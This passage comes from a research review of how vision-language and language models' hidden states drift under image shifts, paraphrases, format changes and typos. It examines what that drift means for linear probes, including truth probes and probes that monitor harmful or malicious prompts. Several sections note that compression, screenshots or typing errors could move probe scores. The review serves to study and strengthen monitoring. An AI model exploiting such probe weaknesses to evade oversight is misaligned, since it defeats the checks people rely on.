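For sideways shifts, the average drift was 4.1% of the control distance and the flip rate was 6.2%. If the flipped copies had moved by 66% of the control distance on average, they would account for the entire drift, even if the other 94% of copies had not moved. Those other copies probably did move somewhat, but the averages cannot rule out that flips contributed a large part of the drift.

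By the same arithmetic, flips are a less plausible explanation for the overlay figure. If the 19.2% of copies that flipped moved by the full control distance, the remaining copies must have moved by about 72% of it on average to produce the overall figure of 77.7%. For flips alone to explain all the drift, the flipped copies would have to move about four times as far as unrelated images lie from each other, which is hard to believe.

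Wani and colleagues count an answer as unchanged when the same listed option has the highest log-probability, but the hidden states behind the 77.7% come from answers in the model's own words. An altered image could therefore leave the top-scoring option unchanged and still lead the model to write a different answer. Direct support for the title would require reporting drift at the last prompt token, only for altered copies with an unchanged answer, alongside a control distance for that position.

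### Changes between neighbouring patches

All these drift figures come from the end of the language model. Wani and colleagues also examined the output of the vision encoder, using a measure called Dirichlet energy. They arrange the patch vectors in a grid that matches the image and measure how much each one differs from its neighbours. In its usual form, with v_i as the vector of patch i, the energy is

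E_dir = Σ ‖v_i − v_j‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches. The energy is low if neighbouring patches have similar vectors and high if the vectors change abruptly across the image. Drift compares the same position in two versions of the input, whereas Dirichlet energy first summarises each version separately and then compares the totals. Two very different sets of patch vectors can therefore have the same energy.

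In the SEED-Bench tests, sideways shifts raised the energy by 10 units on average, while overlays lowered it by 34 and rotations by 73. The standard deviations were large, at 67, 60 and 100 units respectively. Part of the effect may arise because a shift with wrap-around creates an abrupt seam where the picture's old left and right edges meet, while a rotation adds smooth areas if it leaves plain corners.

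Wani and colleagues conclude that copies that change the answer show larger deviations in energy. For shifts, the average change was indeed larger among the copies that changed the answer (15 units) than across all copies (10). For rotations, however, the average fall was smaller among the copies that changed the answer (67 units) than across all copies (73), and for overlays the two averages were almost the same. All these differences are small compared with the standard deviations. Positive and negative changes also cancel out, so the averages are a poor measure of the typical size of the deviation.

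The change in energy also correlates only weakly with drift. Among the copies that changed the answer, the correlation was 0.06 for shifts, 0.07 for rotations and 0.15 for rescaling, and even the last corresponds to only about 2% of the variance. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are modest and that the energy measure does not predict failures better than drift does. The measure does show that the image changes affect the spatial pattern of the patch vectors before they reach the language model, but it explains little about how the later layers turn those effects into drift at the last layer.

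### Noise and missing detail

Wani and colleagues also tested which kind of visual detail the answers depend on, again using Qwen3-VL-2B. They added random noise at five strengths to 400 SEED-Bench images. The noise was restricted to coarse patterns, restricted to fine patterns, or unrestricted. All three kinds changed about half of the answers. Wani and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that VLMs rely mainly on overall shapes and can ignore noise in the fine detail.

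The flip rate is surprisingly high, given that rotating the whole picture by 30 degrees changed only 12.2% of answers. Drawing strong conclusions from this comparison would require repeating the test with the same images, prompt and method of counting flips.

They also removed fine or coarse detail step by step and recorded when the answer first changed. Removing either kind could change the answer. In the two example questions for which they plot the margin, it shrank well before the answer changed, and the same happened in two examples with noise. The margin can therefore reveal an effect on the output that the flip rate misses, but four examples cannot show how common this is. The reported results also don't include distances between hidden states, so they do not show whether drift grew as the margins shrank.

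### Yes-or-no questions about objects

On POPE, a less reliable view of the image can make a model's answers more accurate. Some of the benchmark's questions are about objects that are not in the picture but that a model might expect to find there. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B, which answered no almost every time when given a blank image. When a model had wrongly answered yes about an original image, the altered copies tended to shift its answer back towards no.

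They propose that some false detections rest on weak visual evidence, and that when a small change to the picture disturbs this evidence, the model returns to its default answer. But these changes, especially rotation and rescaling, also made the model miss some objects that were in the picture.

Types of change that caused more flips on POPE also caused more drift and larger changes in Dirichlet energy, and rotation ranked highest. This comparison has only a handful of data points, one for each type of change, so it cannot show whether rotated copies whose hidden states moved further were more likely to change the answer. The default-answer explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the outputs.

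### Does a larger model drift less?

Wani and colleagues claim that robustness does not improve with size, and their evidence on flips covers all three model families. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on SEED-Bench rose from 2B to 8B, while flip rates often stayed level or rose, and the largest models were the most sensitive to overlays. The two LLaVA-OneVision models followed a similar pattern. On MMMU, Gemma-3-12B changed its answers more often than Gemma-3-4B for every type of change. At least one altered copy changed the larger model's answer on 54% of questions, compared with 44% for the smaller model.

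The way Wani and colleagues score answers weakens these comparisons. Qwen3-VL-32B was slightly less accurate on SEED-Bench than the 8B model, which they attribute to scoring by the log-probabilities of fixed options. If this method fails to capture what the 32B model would answer, its flip rate is also hard to interpret.

The problem may be worse for Gemma-3 on MMMU. The published counts of right and wrong answers imply that both sizes answered 214 of the 847 questions correctly, or 25%, which is about what guessing would give with four options per question. Either the models were close to guessing or the scoring method failed to capture most of their ability. In both cases, the flips are weak evidence of how stable a competent answer would be.

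Other results suggest that size can help. In PARC, the benchmark of 22 models described earlier, the larger models in a family scored better. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one altered copy changed the answer for 52% of NaturalBench images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 36% with the 7B version. The safest conclusion is that more parameters do not reliably prevent flips, though the evidence does not show that they make flips more common.

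The comparison of drift by model size covers only the two Gemma-3 models. Wani and colleagues report that the larger model drifted more for nearly every change and readout position. For example, at the last prompt token on MMMU, with no options in the prompt, a rotation moved the 12B model's hidden state by 0.058 in cosine distance and the 4B model's by 0.038. An overlay moved the 12B model's by 0.074 and the 4B model's by 0.050.

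In one exception, the 12B model drifted less than the 4B model for six of the eight types of change on MMMU when they averaged over the tokens of answers to prompts without options. The 12B model drifted more only for rotations and overlays.

The control distance, which is the distance between unrelated images, also differs between the two model sizes. At the free-answer position on SEED-Bench, it was 0.229 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.314 for Gemma-3-12B. Sideways shifts moved the larger model's hidden states further in absolute terms, but the drift in both models was about 10% of their control distance. On MMMU, the shares at this position were 6.2% for the 4B model and 6.5% for the 12B model. Relative to control distance, the two models differed little, except for overlays.

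On MMMU, the average changes in Dirichlet energy for the 4B and 12B models were identical to two decimal places for five of the eight types of change, and almost identical for the other three. Wani and colleagues describe the pattern as unaffected by model size, but we would expect such close agreement if both models used the same vision encoder. In that case, the agreement would not be independent evidence about size, and would suggest that the differences in drift and flips between the two models arise after the encoder, in the connector or the language model.

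### Drift may record a real change in the image

The main objection to calling drift a hidden instability is that a model that can answer questions about where objects are, such as those in SEED-Bench, must change its hidden states when the objects move. If a cup moves 16 pixels to the left, a state that contains its position should change, even though the correct answer to a question about its colour does not.

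The shifts in these experiments can change more than position. Because the image wraps around, a person at the edge of the photograph may end up in two pieces on opposite sides. This may not affect the answer to the question, but a good description of the image would include it.

Information about position can still be present at the last prompt token even when the question does not require it. The geometry described in the previous section leaves a lot of room for information that does not affect the answer, so there is little need to remove it, although a model could in principle discard everything the answer does not require.

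Wani and colleagues respond with additional tests of blur and compression on 100 images from GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. These changes leave every object in place, so drift under them cannot come from the model tracking positions. This is a sensible way to answer the narrow form of the objection, though 100 images is a small sample.

A broader form of the objection still holds, because blur and compression are also real properties of an image. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examined the image vectors of 47 vision encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, for traces of how a picture was taken or processed. The processing attributes included six levels of JPEG compression and three levels each of sharpening and resizing. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) uses the same attributes, along with photographic details such as exposure and camera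 model (one of 88), to diagnose what encoders retain.

If an encoder retains information about an image's compression level, compressing the image should change the encoder's output even when the objects and their positions stay the same. The resulting drift could come from accurately encoding the compression level rather than from errors in encoding the content. The two studies do not establish this for VLMs, because they concern vision encoders, whereas Wani and colleagues measure drift at the last layer of a language model. The later layers might discard the information about compression, keep it, or mix it with information about the content.

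One could test the objection by looking at the direction of the drift. If the hidden state records position, the same shift should move the states of different images in a predictable way, and a larger shift should usually move them further. A classifier trained on some images should then recover the size of the shift in others from the displacement of their hidden states. If the direction varied unpredictably between images, the drift would be harder to explain as a record of position, though the model might still encode position in a way that depends on the rest of the picture.

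Which explanation is right matters little to someone who wants to use a probe as a monitor. A probe for harmful content might also respond to compression because the harmful images in its training data were more heavily compressed than the harmless ones. Saving a harmless picture at a lower quality could then raise the probe's score, even if the VLM encoded both the content and the compression correctly. The experiments on shifted, rotated and compressed images measure distances between hidden states but not movement along any probe direction, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

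## Experiments that change the wording or the format

Rewording a question affects a VLM's computation later in the token sequence than shifting the image does. The language model inside a VLM normally uses a causal mask, so each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the image comes before the question, as most developers recommend, rewording the question cannot change the hidden state of any image token, and drift can begin only at the first word that differs.

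Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, compared the states of image tokens in a full prompt with their states when the image was given alone. When the question came after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and the remaining difference came from the standard instructions before the image. When the question came before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and the similarity for the most affected tokens fell to 0.62. In the usual order, with the question after the image, rewording the question can therefore only change the states of the question's tokens and those at the end of the prompt.

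### Rewording one of two captions

The most detailed measurements at the end of the prompt come from S3E, an evaluation by Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*. The model sees an image and two captions, A and B, and has to choose the one that matches better. One caption is always correct. The other is a rival of one of four kinds:

- a "preserve" caption, which rewrites the correct one without changing its meaning
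- a "lexical" control, which is a second rewrite in different words
- a "stress" caption, which changes an object, an attribute, a relation or the word order so that the caption no longer fits the image
- a random caption from another item

Zhao and colleagues present each pair in both orders and record the hidden state just before the model answers A or B. They tested five small open models with 11,522 stress captions for 7,838 images, drawn from three public collections of captions with near-miss alternatives.

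They tested whether a change of meaning moves the state even when the model still picks the right caption. It did in all five models, and in at least 99.9% of items it moved the state further than the lexical control did. This is unsurprising, because a state that helps to choose between two captions has to reflect what they mean. The control results are more useful for studying benign perturbations, because they measure how far the state moves when only the wording of the rival caption changes.

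The table gives the average cosine distances. The figures for unrelated captions follow from the differences that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Model | Rewording | Changed meaning | Unrelated caption | Rewording as share of changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0096 | 0.0112 | 3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0032 | 0.0413 | 0.0812 | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0063 | 0.0254 | 0.0410 | 25% |
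| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0651 | 0.1332 | 0.1479 | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1362 | 0.2655 | 0.2360 | 51% |

The raw distances for rewording differ by a factor of several hundred between models. Part of this may reflect the coordinates each model uses, so the shares in the last column are better for comparing models, though they still range from almost nothing to half.

The shares are larger when the distances are converted to angles. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average distances correspond to angles of about 30 degrees for rewording and 43 degrees for a change of meaning, so the rewording angle is 71% of the other. In Gemma-3-4B, the angles are about 1.4 and 8 degrees, a ratio of 18%.

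Within the Qwen3-VL family, rewording the rival caption moved the hidden states of larger models more, both in absolute terms and relative to the movement caused by a change of meaning. Three models measured at different layers are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that hidden states are less sensitive to wording in larger models.

The image, the instruction and the correct caption all stay in the prompt when an unrelated caption is used, so the distances for unrelated captions are not control distances in the usual sense. In 85% of items, Qwen3-VL-8B's state moved further for a caption with a changed detail than for a caption about something else, so distance does not simply increase with how different the two texts are.

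### What the control figures compare

The reference state for these distances is most likely the state for the trial with the preserve caption, though the paper describes it in more than one way. The formula in the main text uses the state for the correct caption, but the distances are labeled "preserve-anchored" in the results table, and the two captions are treated as the same in an appendix. The list of prompts that Zhao and colleagues ran includes only the four kinds of rival, with no separate trial for the correct caption.

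On that reading, the control figures compare two prompts that each contain two correct captions and differ only in the wording of one caption, which would be a reasonable test of rewording. However, the human check of 120 examples covered the preserve captions, 96.7% of which passed, and the stress captions. It includes no pass rate for the lexical controls, so we don't know how many changed the meaning.

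The model's answer can also change, which is a bigger problem. If both captions are correct, either letter is acceptable, and Zhao and colleagues do not require the model to choose the same one each time. They filter for correctness only in the trials where the meaning changes. If a model answers A for one wording and B for the other, the hidden state just before the answer will differ for that reason alone. The control figures therefore include both drift that occurs while the answer stays the same and movement that accompanies a change of answer.

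A choice between two correct captions is close to a toss-up, whereas a choice between a correct and an incorrect caption is usually clear. Some of the movement in the hidden states attributed to the change of meaning could therefore reflect the model becoming more certain of its answer.

Zhao and colleagues try to rule this out. When they adjust for the margin and for the overlap between the captions' words, changing the meaning still has a larger effect than rewording in every model. The difference shrinks from 0.038 to 0.011 in InternVL3-2B and from 0.019 to 0.013 in Qwen3-VL-2B, but hardly changes in Gemma-3-4B. They also repeat the comparison on the half of the items with the most similar margins, but those margins could still differ by up to 2.3 in Qwen3-VL-2B and 8.75 in Qwen3-VL-4B. Even a difference of 2.3 changes the odds between the two letters about tenfold.

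The choice of layer is another limitation. Zhao and colleagues report one layer per model, chosen because it responds strongly to changed meaning. If changed meaning moves the state unusually far at that layer, the effect of rewording will look relatively smaller there than at other layers. They also report an average over the upper half of the layers, but only for changed meaning, so readers cannot check the ratio there.

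For Qwen3-VL-2B, that average is 0.030, higher than the 0.025 at the chosen layer, so the selection rule did not simply pick the layer with the largest distance.

### The steering check

Zhao and colleagues also ran a small intervention on two models. They found the main direction along which the hidden states varied in trials with a changed meaning, then compared the effect of pushing the state along it with that of a push in one random direction. At layers 26 to 28 of Qwen3-VL-4B and layers 27 and 30 of Gemma-3-4B, pushing along the main direction reversed 47 to 49% of the answers, while the random push reversed at most 0.5%. At layer 24 of Qwen3-VL-4B, which was used for the distances in the table, pushing along the main direction reversed only 3.3%.

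Each pair of captions appears in both orders, so the correct letter is A half the time and B the other half. This may explain why the flip rate stops just short of half. The main direction of variation could be the one that separates states that precede an answer of A from states that precede an answer of B. If so, pushing every state towards one letter would reverse only the answers that had been the other letter.

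If so, the check confirms that the direction for the answer letter affects that letter, but it provides little evidence about rewording. The published comparison also doesn't include a push along a direction derived from rewordings.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a larger displacement can reflect "differentiation as well as fragility", because a state that moves far when the meaning changes may be separating right from wrong more clearly. This explanation is weaker for rewording, which leaves the meaning unchanged. Even then, the state could encode the exact words without harming the answer, just as it could encode an object's position in an image.

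### Does the state move further when the answer changes?

S3E cannot separate control trials that kept the answer from those that changed it. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare the two directly, for both rephrased questions and altered images. They had Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, write ten rephrasings of each question. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?".

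Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a different answer to at least one rephrasing for about a third of the questions in NaturalBench. When the questions were translated into 11 other languages, with a request to answer in English, at least one answer changed for 39% of them. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a language model wrote the new versions and may have altered the meaning of a few.

To study the activations, Rosenfeld and colleagues collected hundreds of triplets. Each has an original input s, a perturbed copy s_p with the same answer and a perturbed copy s_q with a different answer. At every layer, they compare two L2 distances:

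‖a(s) − a(s_p)‖ and ‖a(s) − a(s_q)‖

where a(·) stands for the activations at that layer. On average, the copies that changed the answer moved at least as far as the others at every layer. For image changes, the gap between the two groups narrowed in the last layers. For rephrasings, it narrowed and then widened again towards the end.

Rosenfeld and colleagues find the narrowing surprising because the outputs have to diverge in the last layers. It is less surprising because L2 distance includes movement in every direction, and most directions don't affect the answer.

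Rosenfeld and colleagues plot the curves but don't report the values or an effect size, and they don't name the model. They scale the distances separately at each layer, so a narrower gap in the plot need not mean a smaller gap in the original units. They also don't say which tokens they take the hidden states from. This matters for rephrasings, because two questions of different lengths have no natural one-to-one match between tokens.

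The perturbations that changed the answer may also have been stronger. Each triplet uses the same original image and question, but the type and strength of the change can differ. If s_q is a rotated image and s_p a slightly shifted one, the rotation could both move the hidden state further and change the answer more often. Matching the triplets by type of change would show whether distance still helps predict a changed answer when the type is the same.

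In the same study, rewording and image changes also seem to flip answers in different ways. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, the correlation between the model's confidence and the stability of its answer was 0.76 for image changes but 0.28 for rephrasings. Low confidence therefore seems to explain much of the instability under image changes and less of it under rewording.

One possible reason is that the model gets its answer more directly from the question than from the image. Abhinandan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with the question placed after the image. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking attention from that position to the image had no effect. The image still mattered indirectly, because the question's tokens had already taken in information from it.

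### Paraphrases in CLIP-type models

CLIP-type models score how well an image matches a caption rather than answering questions. They turn each into a vector and take the cosine between the two. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested how paraphrases affect this score in nine such models. Its benchmark, LGIP, uses 40,000 photographs with five captions each.

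With u as the image vector and v as the caption vector, both of length one, the score is

s = u · v

For a fixed image, this works like a linear probe with u as its direction. Lee's main measure, the invariance error, is the average of |u · (v − v′)| over paraphrases, where v′ is the vector of the paraphrase. It ignores drift at right angles to u, so the error can be small even when paraphrasing moves the vector a lot.

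Lee also replaced single words in the captions to change the object, colour or number. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Average change in score under paraphrase | Average drop in score when meaning changes | Original caption scores higher than the changed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 91% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 90% |
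| SigLIP base (224 pixels) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47% |
| SigLIP large (384 pixels) | 0.013 | 0.002 | 54% |
| SigLIP2 base (224 pixels) | 0.041 | 0.008 | 65% |

In the five models from the CLIP, OpenCLIP and EVA02 families, changing a caption's meaning lowered the score, and paraphrasing the caption changed the score by 17 to 33% as much. Many of these paraphrases were very mild, such as adding "a photo of" or "In this image" before the caption. When Lee used synonyms, passive constructions and reordered clauses instead, the error rose by almost half in the OpenCLIP models and more than doubled in EVA02-CLIP, an increase that a test made only of fixed templates would have missed.

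The SigLIP results are harder to believe. When a caption was changed to name a different object, the smaller SigLIP models gave the original the higher score less than half the time, although they do well on standard object recognition tests. Lee attributes the gap to the training objective, which scores each image and caption separately instead of ranking captions against each other. A fault in how the experiment fed text to these models could produce a similar pattern, though Lee's use of each model's official preprocessing makes this less likely.

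LGIP is also only indirectly relevant to VLMs. It changes only the text encoder's input, and many VLMs use the vision encoder of a CLIP-type model but not its text encoder.

### The same content as text and as an image

Turning text into a picture of it is a much larger change of format. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) introduces two benchmarks to study this change. The first, REST, presents each question as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. The questions come from two multiple-choice benchmarks, a set of mathematical word problems, and 150 new puzzles that use systems of equations.

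The models also transcribe each picture, and the main results include only questions that a model transcribed correctly. A misread word is therefore unlikely to explain a different answer. The consistency score is the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer in all three formats.

Among the 15 models, GPT-5-mini scored highest at 90.7%, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 84.7%, Gemma-3-12B 75.8%, Gemma-3-4B 53.9% and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny 6.6%. The lowest scores partly reflect a lack of ability, since a model that cannot solve a problem may give a different wrong answer each time. Most models did better with text, but InternVL3-2B solved 14% of the equation puzzles as text and 33% as pictures.

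REST does not compare two text versions of the same question, so we cannot tell how much of the inconsistency comes from using pictures and how much would occur with any change to the prompt. The models reasoned step by step before answering, so a slight difference early on could lead to a different answer.

Two other studies support the view that images have an effect of their own. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces single concepts in a question with images and reports that accuracy falls by 13.5 percentage points with one replacement and by around 20 with more. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the longer input was not the cause. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) cautions that most tests use artificially rendered text, which can make a rendering problem look like a weakness in perception, so it adds real pages from research papers and Wikipedia.

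The second benchmark, REST+, varies how the picture looks. It shows 1,085 questions in three fonts at three resolutions, plus one coloured version. The most consistent model, InternVL3-14B, gave the same answer to the text version and every correctly transcribed picture for 72.1% of the questions. The font made little difference to accuracy, but low resolution reduced consistency in several models.

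van Sprang and colleagues also conclude that coloured text helps, and 13 of the 15 models did score higher on red text than on black text at the same resolution. However, each question appeared in only one of six colours, so each colour covers about 180 questions, and the red ones were largely the same for every model. If those questions were slightly easier than average, most models would appear to prefer red.

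### Internal similarity between text and images

REST measures answers, so van Sprang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the hidden states of the open models. They took 1,000 items from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and presented each as the photograph, an image of the written label, and the label as text. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each version. They then checked whether the text state nearest to each image's state, by cosine, belonged to the matching label, and repeated the search from text to image. The similarity score is the share of correct matches at each model's best layer.

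Models with higher similarity scores tended to be more consistent on REST. Pictures of labels matched the text labels better than photographs did. According to the abstract, inconsistent reasoning arises when text and images occupy "distinct regions of the joint space".

The similarity score does not measure this separation, however. Suppose we add the same vector c to every image state, at right angles to all the text states. For an image state i and a text state t, the cosine becomes

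(i · t) / (‖i + c‖ ‖t‖)

For a given image, the first factor in the denominator is the same for every text state, so the ranking doesn't change and the image still matches its label. We can move the images as far from the text as we like by making c longer, without changing the score. A model could therefore have a perfect similarity score and a large gap between text and images.

The correlation may also have a simpler explanation. More capable models may be better at both matching images with labels and answering consistently, and van Sprang and colleagues find that REST scores rise with MMMU scores. Choosing the best layer for each model also adds some flexibility to the analysis. They describe the result as a correlation and suggest testing whether training models to bring the two kinds of state closer together improves consistency.

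The experiment does not settle the main question about drift when the answer stays the same. It uses short labels instead of the REST questions, and it does not compare the hidden states for questions that got the same answer in both formats with those for questions that did not.

### When a format change changes the task

Schmalfuss and colleagues check that the correct answer stays the same. This test works well for paraphrases but is too permissive for changes of format, because a reformatted question can have the same correct answer and still require the model to do something different.

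Turning text into a picture adds a reading step, even if the model reads without error. The added work is more obvious in a chess test by van Sprang and colleagues, who asked yes-or-no questions about the same positions shown as a photograph, a diagram or text. GPT-5-mini answered 96% correctly from the text, 94% from the diagram and 62% from the photograph. Recovering the position from a photograph is a harder visual task.

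Offering answer options also changes the task, because the model can compare them instead of producing its own answer. Wani and colleagues found different amounts of drift with and without options in the prompt. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, paraphrases left the main route of visual information unchanged, but switching between multiple-choice and open answers changed it for recognition tasks.

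Reordering the options keeps the content but changes the letter the model has to produce. To answer correctly, the model therefore has to move the hidden state before the answer along the directions that separate the letters. The order can also affect accuracy. In the S3E trials with a changed meaning, Qwen3-VL-2B chose correctly 97% of the time when the right caption came first and 86% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B did better when the right caption came second, at 93% compared with 84% when it came first.

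Moving the question in front of the image is harder to classify, because the words, the image and the required answer stay the same, but Abhinandan and colleagues found lower accuracy in four of five models. On NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 35% to 27% when a group of questions counted as correct only if every answer was right. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to every question, and Gemma-3-27B showed no significant difference.

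Moving the question also changed which part of the input the answer position relied on. When the question came first, blocking attention from the answer position to the image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 9.6 points, while blocking attention to the question did not lower it. The pattern was reversed when the question came last.

We should judge from the prompt alone whether a new format changes the task. It does if it requires a different output or an extra step, such as reading or comparing options. If we judged by the model's internal computation instead, every failure under a new format could count as a change of task, and no model could fail a robustness test. Turning text into a picture changes the task because the model must now read the text from the image. Moving the question is a benign change, though some models handle it badly.

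This distinction matters for interpreting drift, since a model doing a different task can be expected to have different hidden states. But a harmful request is just as harmful when a user sends it as a screenshot, so a probe used for monitoring has to detect it in both formats, even if the change of format also changes the model's task.

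## Tests of trained probes on paraphrases and typing errors

Most tests of trained probes on reworded or misspelt input used language models that received only text. The exception is a study by Yu and Lee, who probed VLMs for dog breeds and included a photograph in every prompt. The text-only results can suggest how a probe on a VLM might fail, but not how often it would.

### A changed verb and a dog-breed probe

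Yu and Lee trained a separate linear probe on the last prompt token at every layer of three VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL). They tested the frozen probes on two rewordings of the training question, which asked whether the image showed an animal. One rewording replaced "image" with "picture", and the other replaced "show" with "feature". The photograph and the model's answer stayed the same in every comparison.

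The effect on probe accuracy depended on the layer. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy changed little in layers 1 to 4 and then fell, and at layer 13 the new verb lowered it by about 40%. It recovered from layer 14 onward and came close to the accuracy for the original question in the deeper layers. LLaVA-Next showed the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL, the probes stayed accurate in the first layer, did poorly from there through layer 10, and had recovered by the last eight layers.

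Yu and Lee conclude that the model combines the picture with the wording of the question in the layers where accuracy falls. This is plausible, but the drop does not show that the last token lost information about the breed. The probe has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each breed k, and it picks the breed with the highest score:

s_k(h) = w_k · h + b_k

Suppose the new verb adds the same vector c to the hidden state for every photograph. The score of breed k then changes by w_k · c, which is the same for all photographs but differs between breeds. The probe then predicts a few breeds too often, whatever the picture shows, and its accuracy can fall sharply even though the differences between the photographs' hidden states have not changed. To test this, one could estimate the average shift from a few photographs and subtract it before applying the probe. Retraining the probe on the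 reworded question would be a more general check.

When Yu and Lee asked for "1 or 0" instead of yes or no, probe accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 rose from layer 12 to layer 15 but then declined in the deeper layers, where it had recovered for reworded questions. A shared shift could also explain this pattern. A model about to write "1" needs a different final state from one about to write "yes", and this difference could be much the same for every breed.

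The experiment shows that a frozen probe on a VLM can fail while the model's answer stays the same. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is, because it tested only two one-word substitutions in a single question, and the breed did not matter to the answer. The probe was also trained on only one question, so its training did not penalize reliance on the question's wording. A probe trained on several wordings might have lost much less performance.

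### Truth probes retrained on unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes to test whether true and false statements remain separable when the text looks less like a model's training data. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. True-False consists of simple factual statements, while MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA consist of questions, which they joined to a correct or an incorrect answer. The changes to the text included typos and punctuation noise of increasing strength, the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, and machine translation.

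Because the probes were retrained, a lower AUC means that the states of true and false statements became harder for that type of probe to tell apart. A change of direction alone, such as one rotation shared by all French statements, would not lower the AUC, because a retrained probe can be fitted to the new direction.

To compare such different changes on one scale, Haller and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a text is by its perplexity:

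PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_{i−1}))

Here u_i is the i-th of N tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to it given the preceding tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as if 20 tokens were equally likely. A check on OLMo, a model whose training data are public, confirmed that perplexity is closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occur in those data.

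They then plot the AUC for each version of a dataset against its average perplexity, fit a straight line, and use its slope as their measure of robustness. A slope of zero means unfamiliar text is as easy to classify as familiar text, and a steep negative slope means the AUC falls quickly as perplexity rises.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on the original True-False statements was at least 0.96, and it fell as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a small neural network. The AUC also fell on the other datasets, where it started as low as 0.75.

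The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues describe the slope as standardised, yet they report −1.76 for MMLU. If they had divided both variables by their standard deviations, as is usual, a slope with one predictor would equal the correlation and could not go below −1. They must have scaled the variables differently, perhaps with standard deviations taken across several datasets. Another analysis of MMLU, with the same model and type of probe, gave a slope of −0.53. Relying on the sign of the slopes is therefore safer than using them to rank models or datasets.

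The comparison of model sizes is one such ranking. With the neural-network probe, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope, at −1.53, and Gemma-3-4B the flattest, at −0.07. Haller and colleagues suggest that larger models may have less robust representations. But larger models have longer hidden states, so a probe must fit more weights to the same number of statements and may be more sensitive to noise.

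### Did the answer stay the same?

Haller and colleagues also asked the model itself whether each statement was true, after showing it six examples, and used the probability of the answer "true" as the score. On the True-False statements, this score started with a similarly high AUC but had a steeper slope than either probe, at −0.64. The model's answers therefore became less reliable along with its hidden states, so the experiment does not cleanly show different representations behind the same answer.

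They come closer to such a case by repeating the analysis on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly. The AUC was higher for these questions than for the full set, but it fell at least as steeply. The slope was −0.67 for both the neural-network probe and the model's own judgment, compared with −0.53 and −0.59, respectively, on the full set. Haller and colleagues conclude that a correct answer does not indicate a robust representation. However, they appear to have selected the questions by the model's answers to the original benchmark, so the model may have answered the misspelt or translated versions wrongly.

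The decline may also have occurred because some changes removed information from the text. A typo in the name of a city or a drug can leave a human reader unsure which one is meant, and then no classifier could tell whether the statement is true. Testing how well people judge the perturbed statements would show how much of the decline to expect from any reader. Without such a test, the results support the claim that truth becomes harder to read from hidden states under heavy noise, but not the claim that a weakness in the model's knowledge causes the decline.

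Familiarity does not fully explain the effect of translation, which hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUC more than expected from the other changes. Machine translation may have introduced errors, or the model may separate true and false statements less well in French and Spanish than in English. Negation had no measurable effect on the retrained neural-network probe. Earlier frozen probes had failed on negated statements, which Haller and colleagues attribute to the trained probe rather than the model's representation.

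The decline also varied by topic. In MMLU, sociology and marketing stayed separable when the text became less familiar, while world history started with a high AUC and fell sharply. Topics with lower initial perplexity were not necessarily more robust. History questions tend to be long, which may have contributed to the drop, since longer texts have more places where noise can interfere.

Dies and colleagues changed the training labels of their truth probes, not the text, so their study is only indirect evidence about rewording. They tested 21 models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Retraining with fictional or invented statements labelled as true typically changed the probe's classification of fewer than 8% of the true statements it had previously accepted, and fewer than 2% of those about cities.

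Prompting had a much larger effect. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the fictional or invented statements in the prompt, then asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. With invented statements about cities, the median model changed its answer on about half of the statements it had previously called true. For word meanings, the share was 49 to 67%, depending on the method used to invent the words. Familiar fictional statements had less effect, with medians of 17 to 34% across these two topics.

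The probe experiment changed only the classifier and left the hidden states of the test statements the same, whereas in the prompting experiment the model had to read 100 additional statements. The results therefore don't establish that a model's internal representation of truth is more stable than its answers. To compare the two, one would have to record the hidden states of the test statements with the 100 additional statements in the prompt and apply the original probe.

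### Typing errors and false alarms

A probe that detects malicious prompts has to work on text that people type in a hurry. David and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Zenity, measured how ordinary typing errors affect such a probe. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, but they used public models and datasets and published their code.

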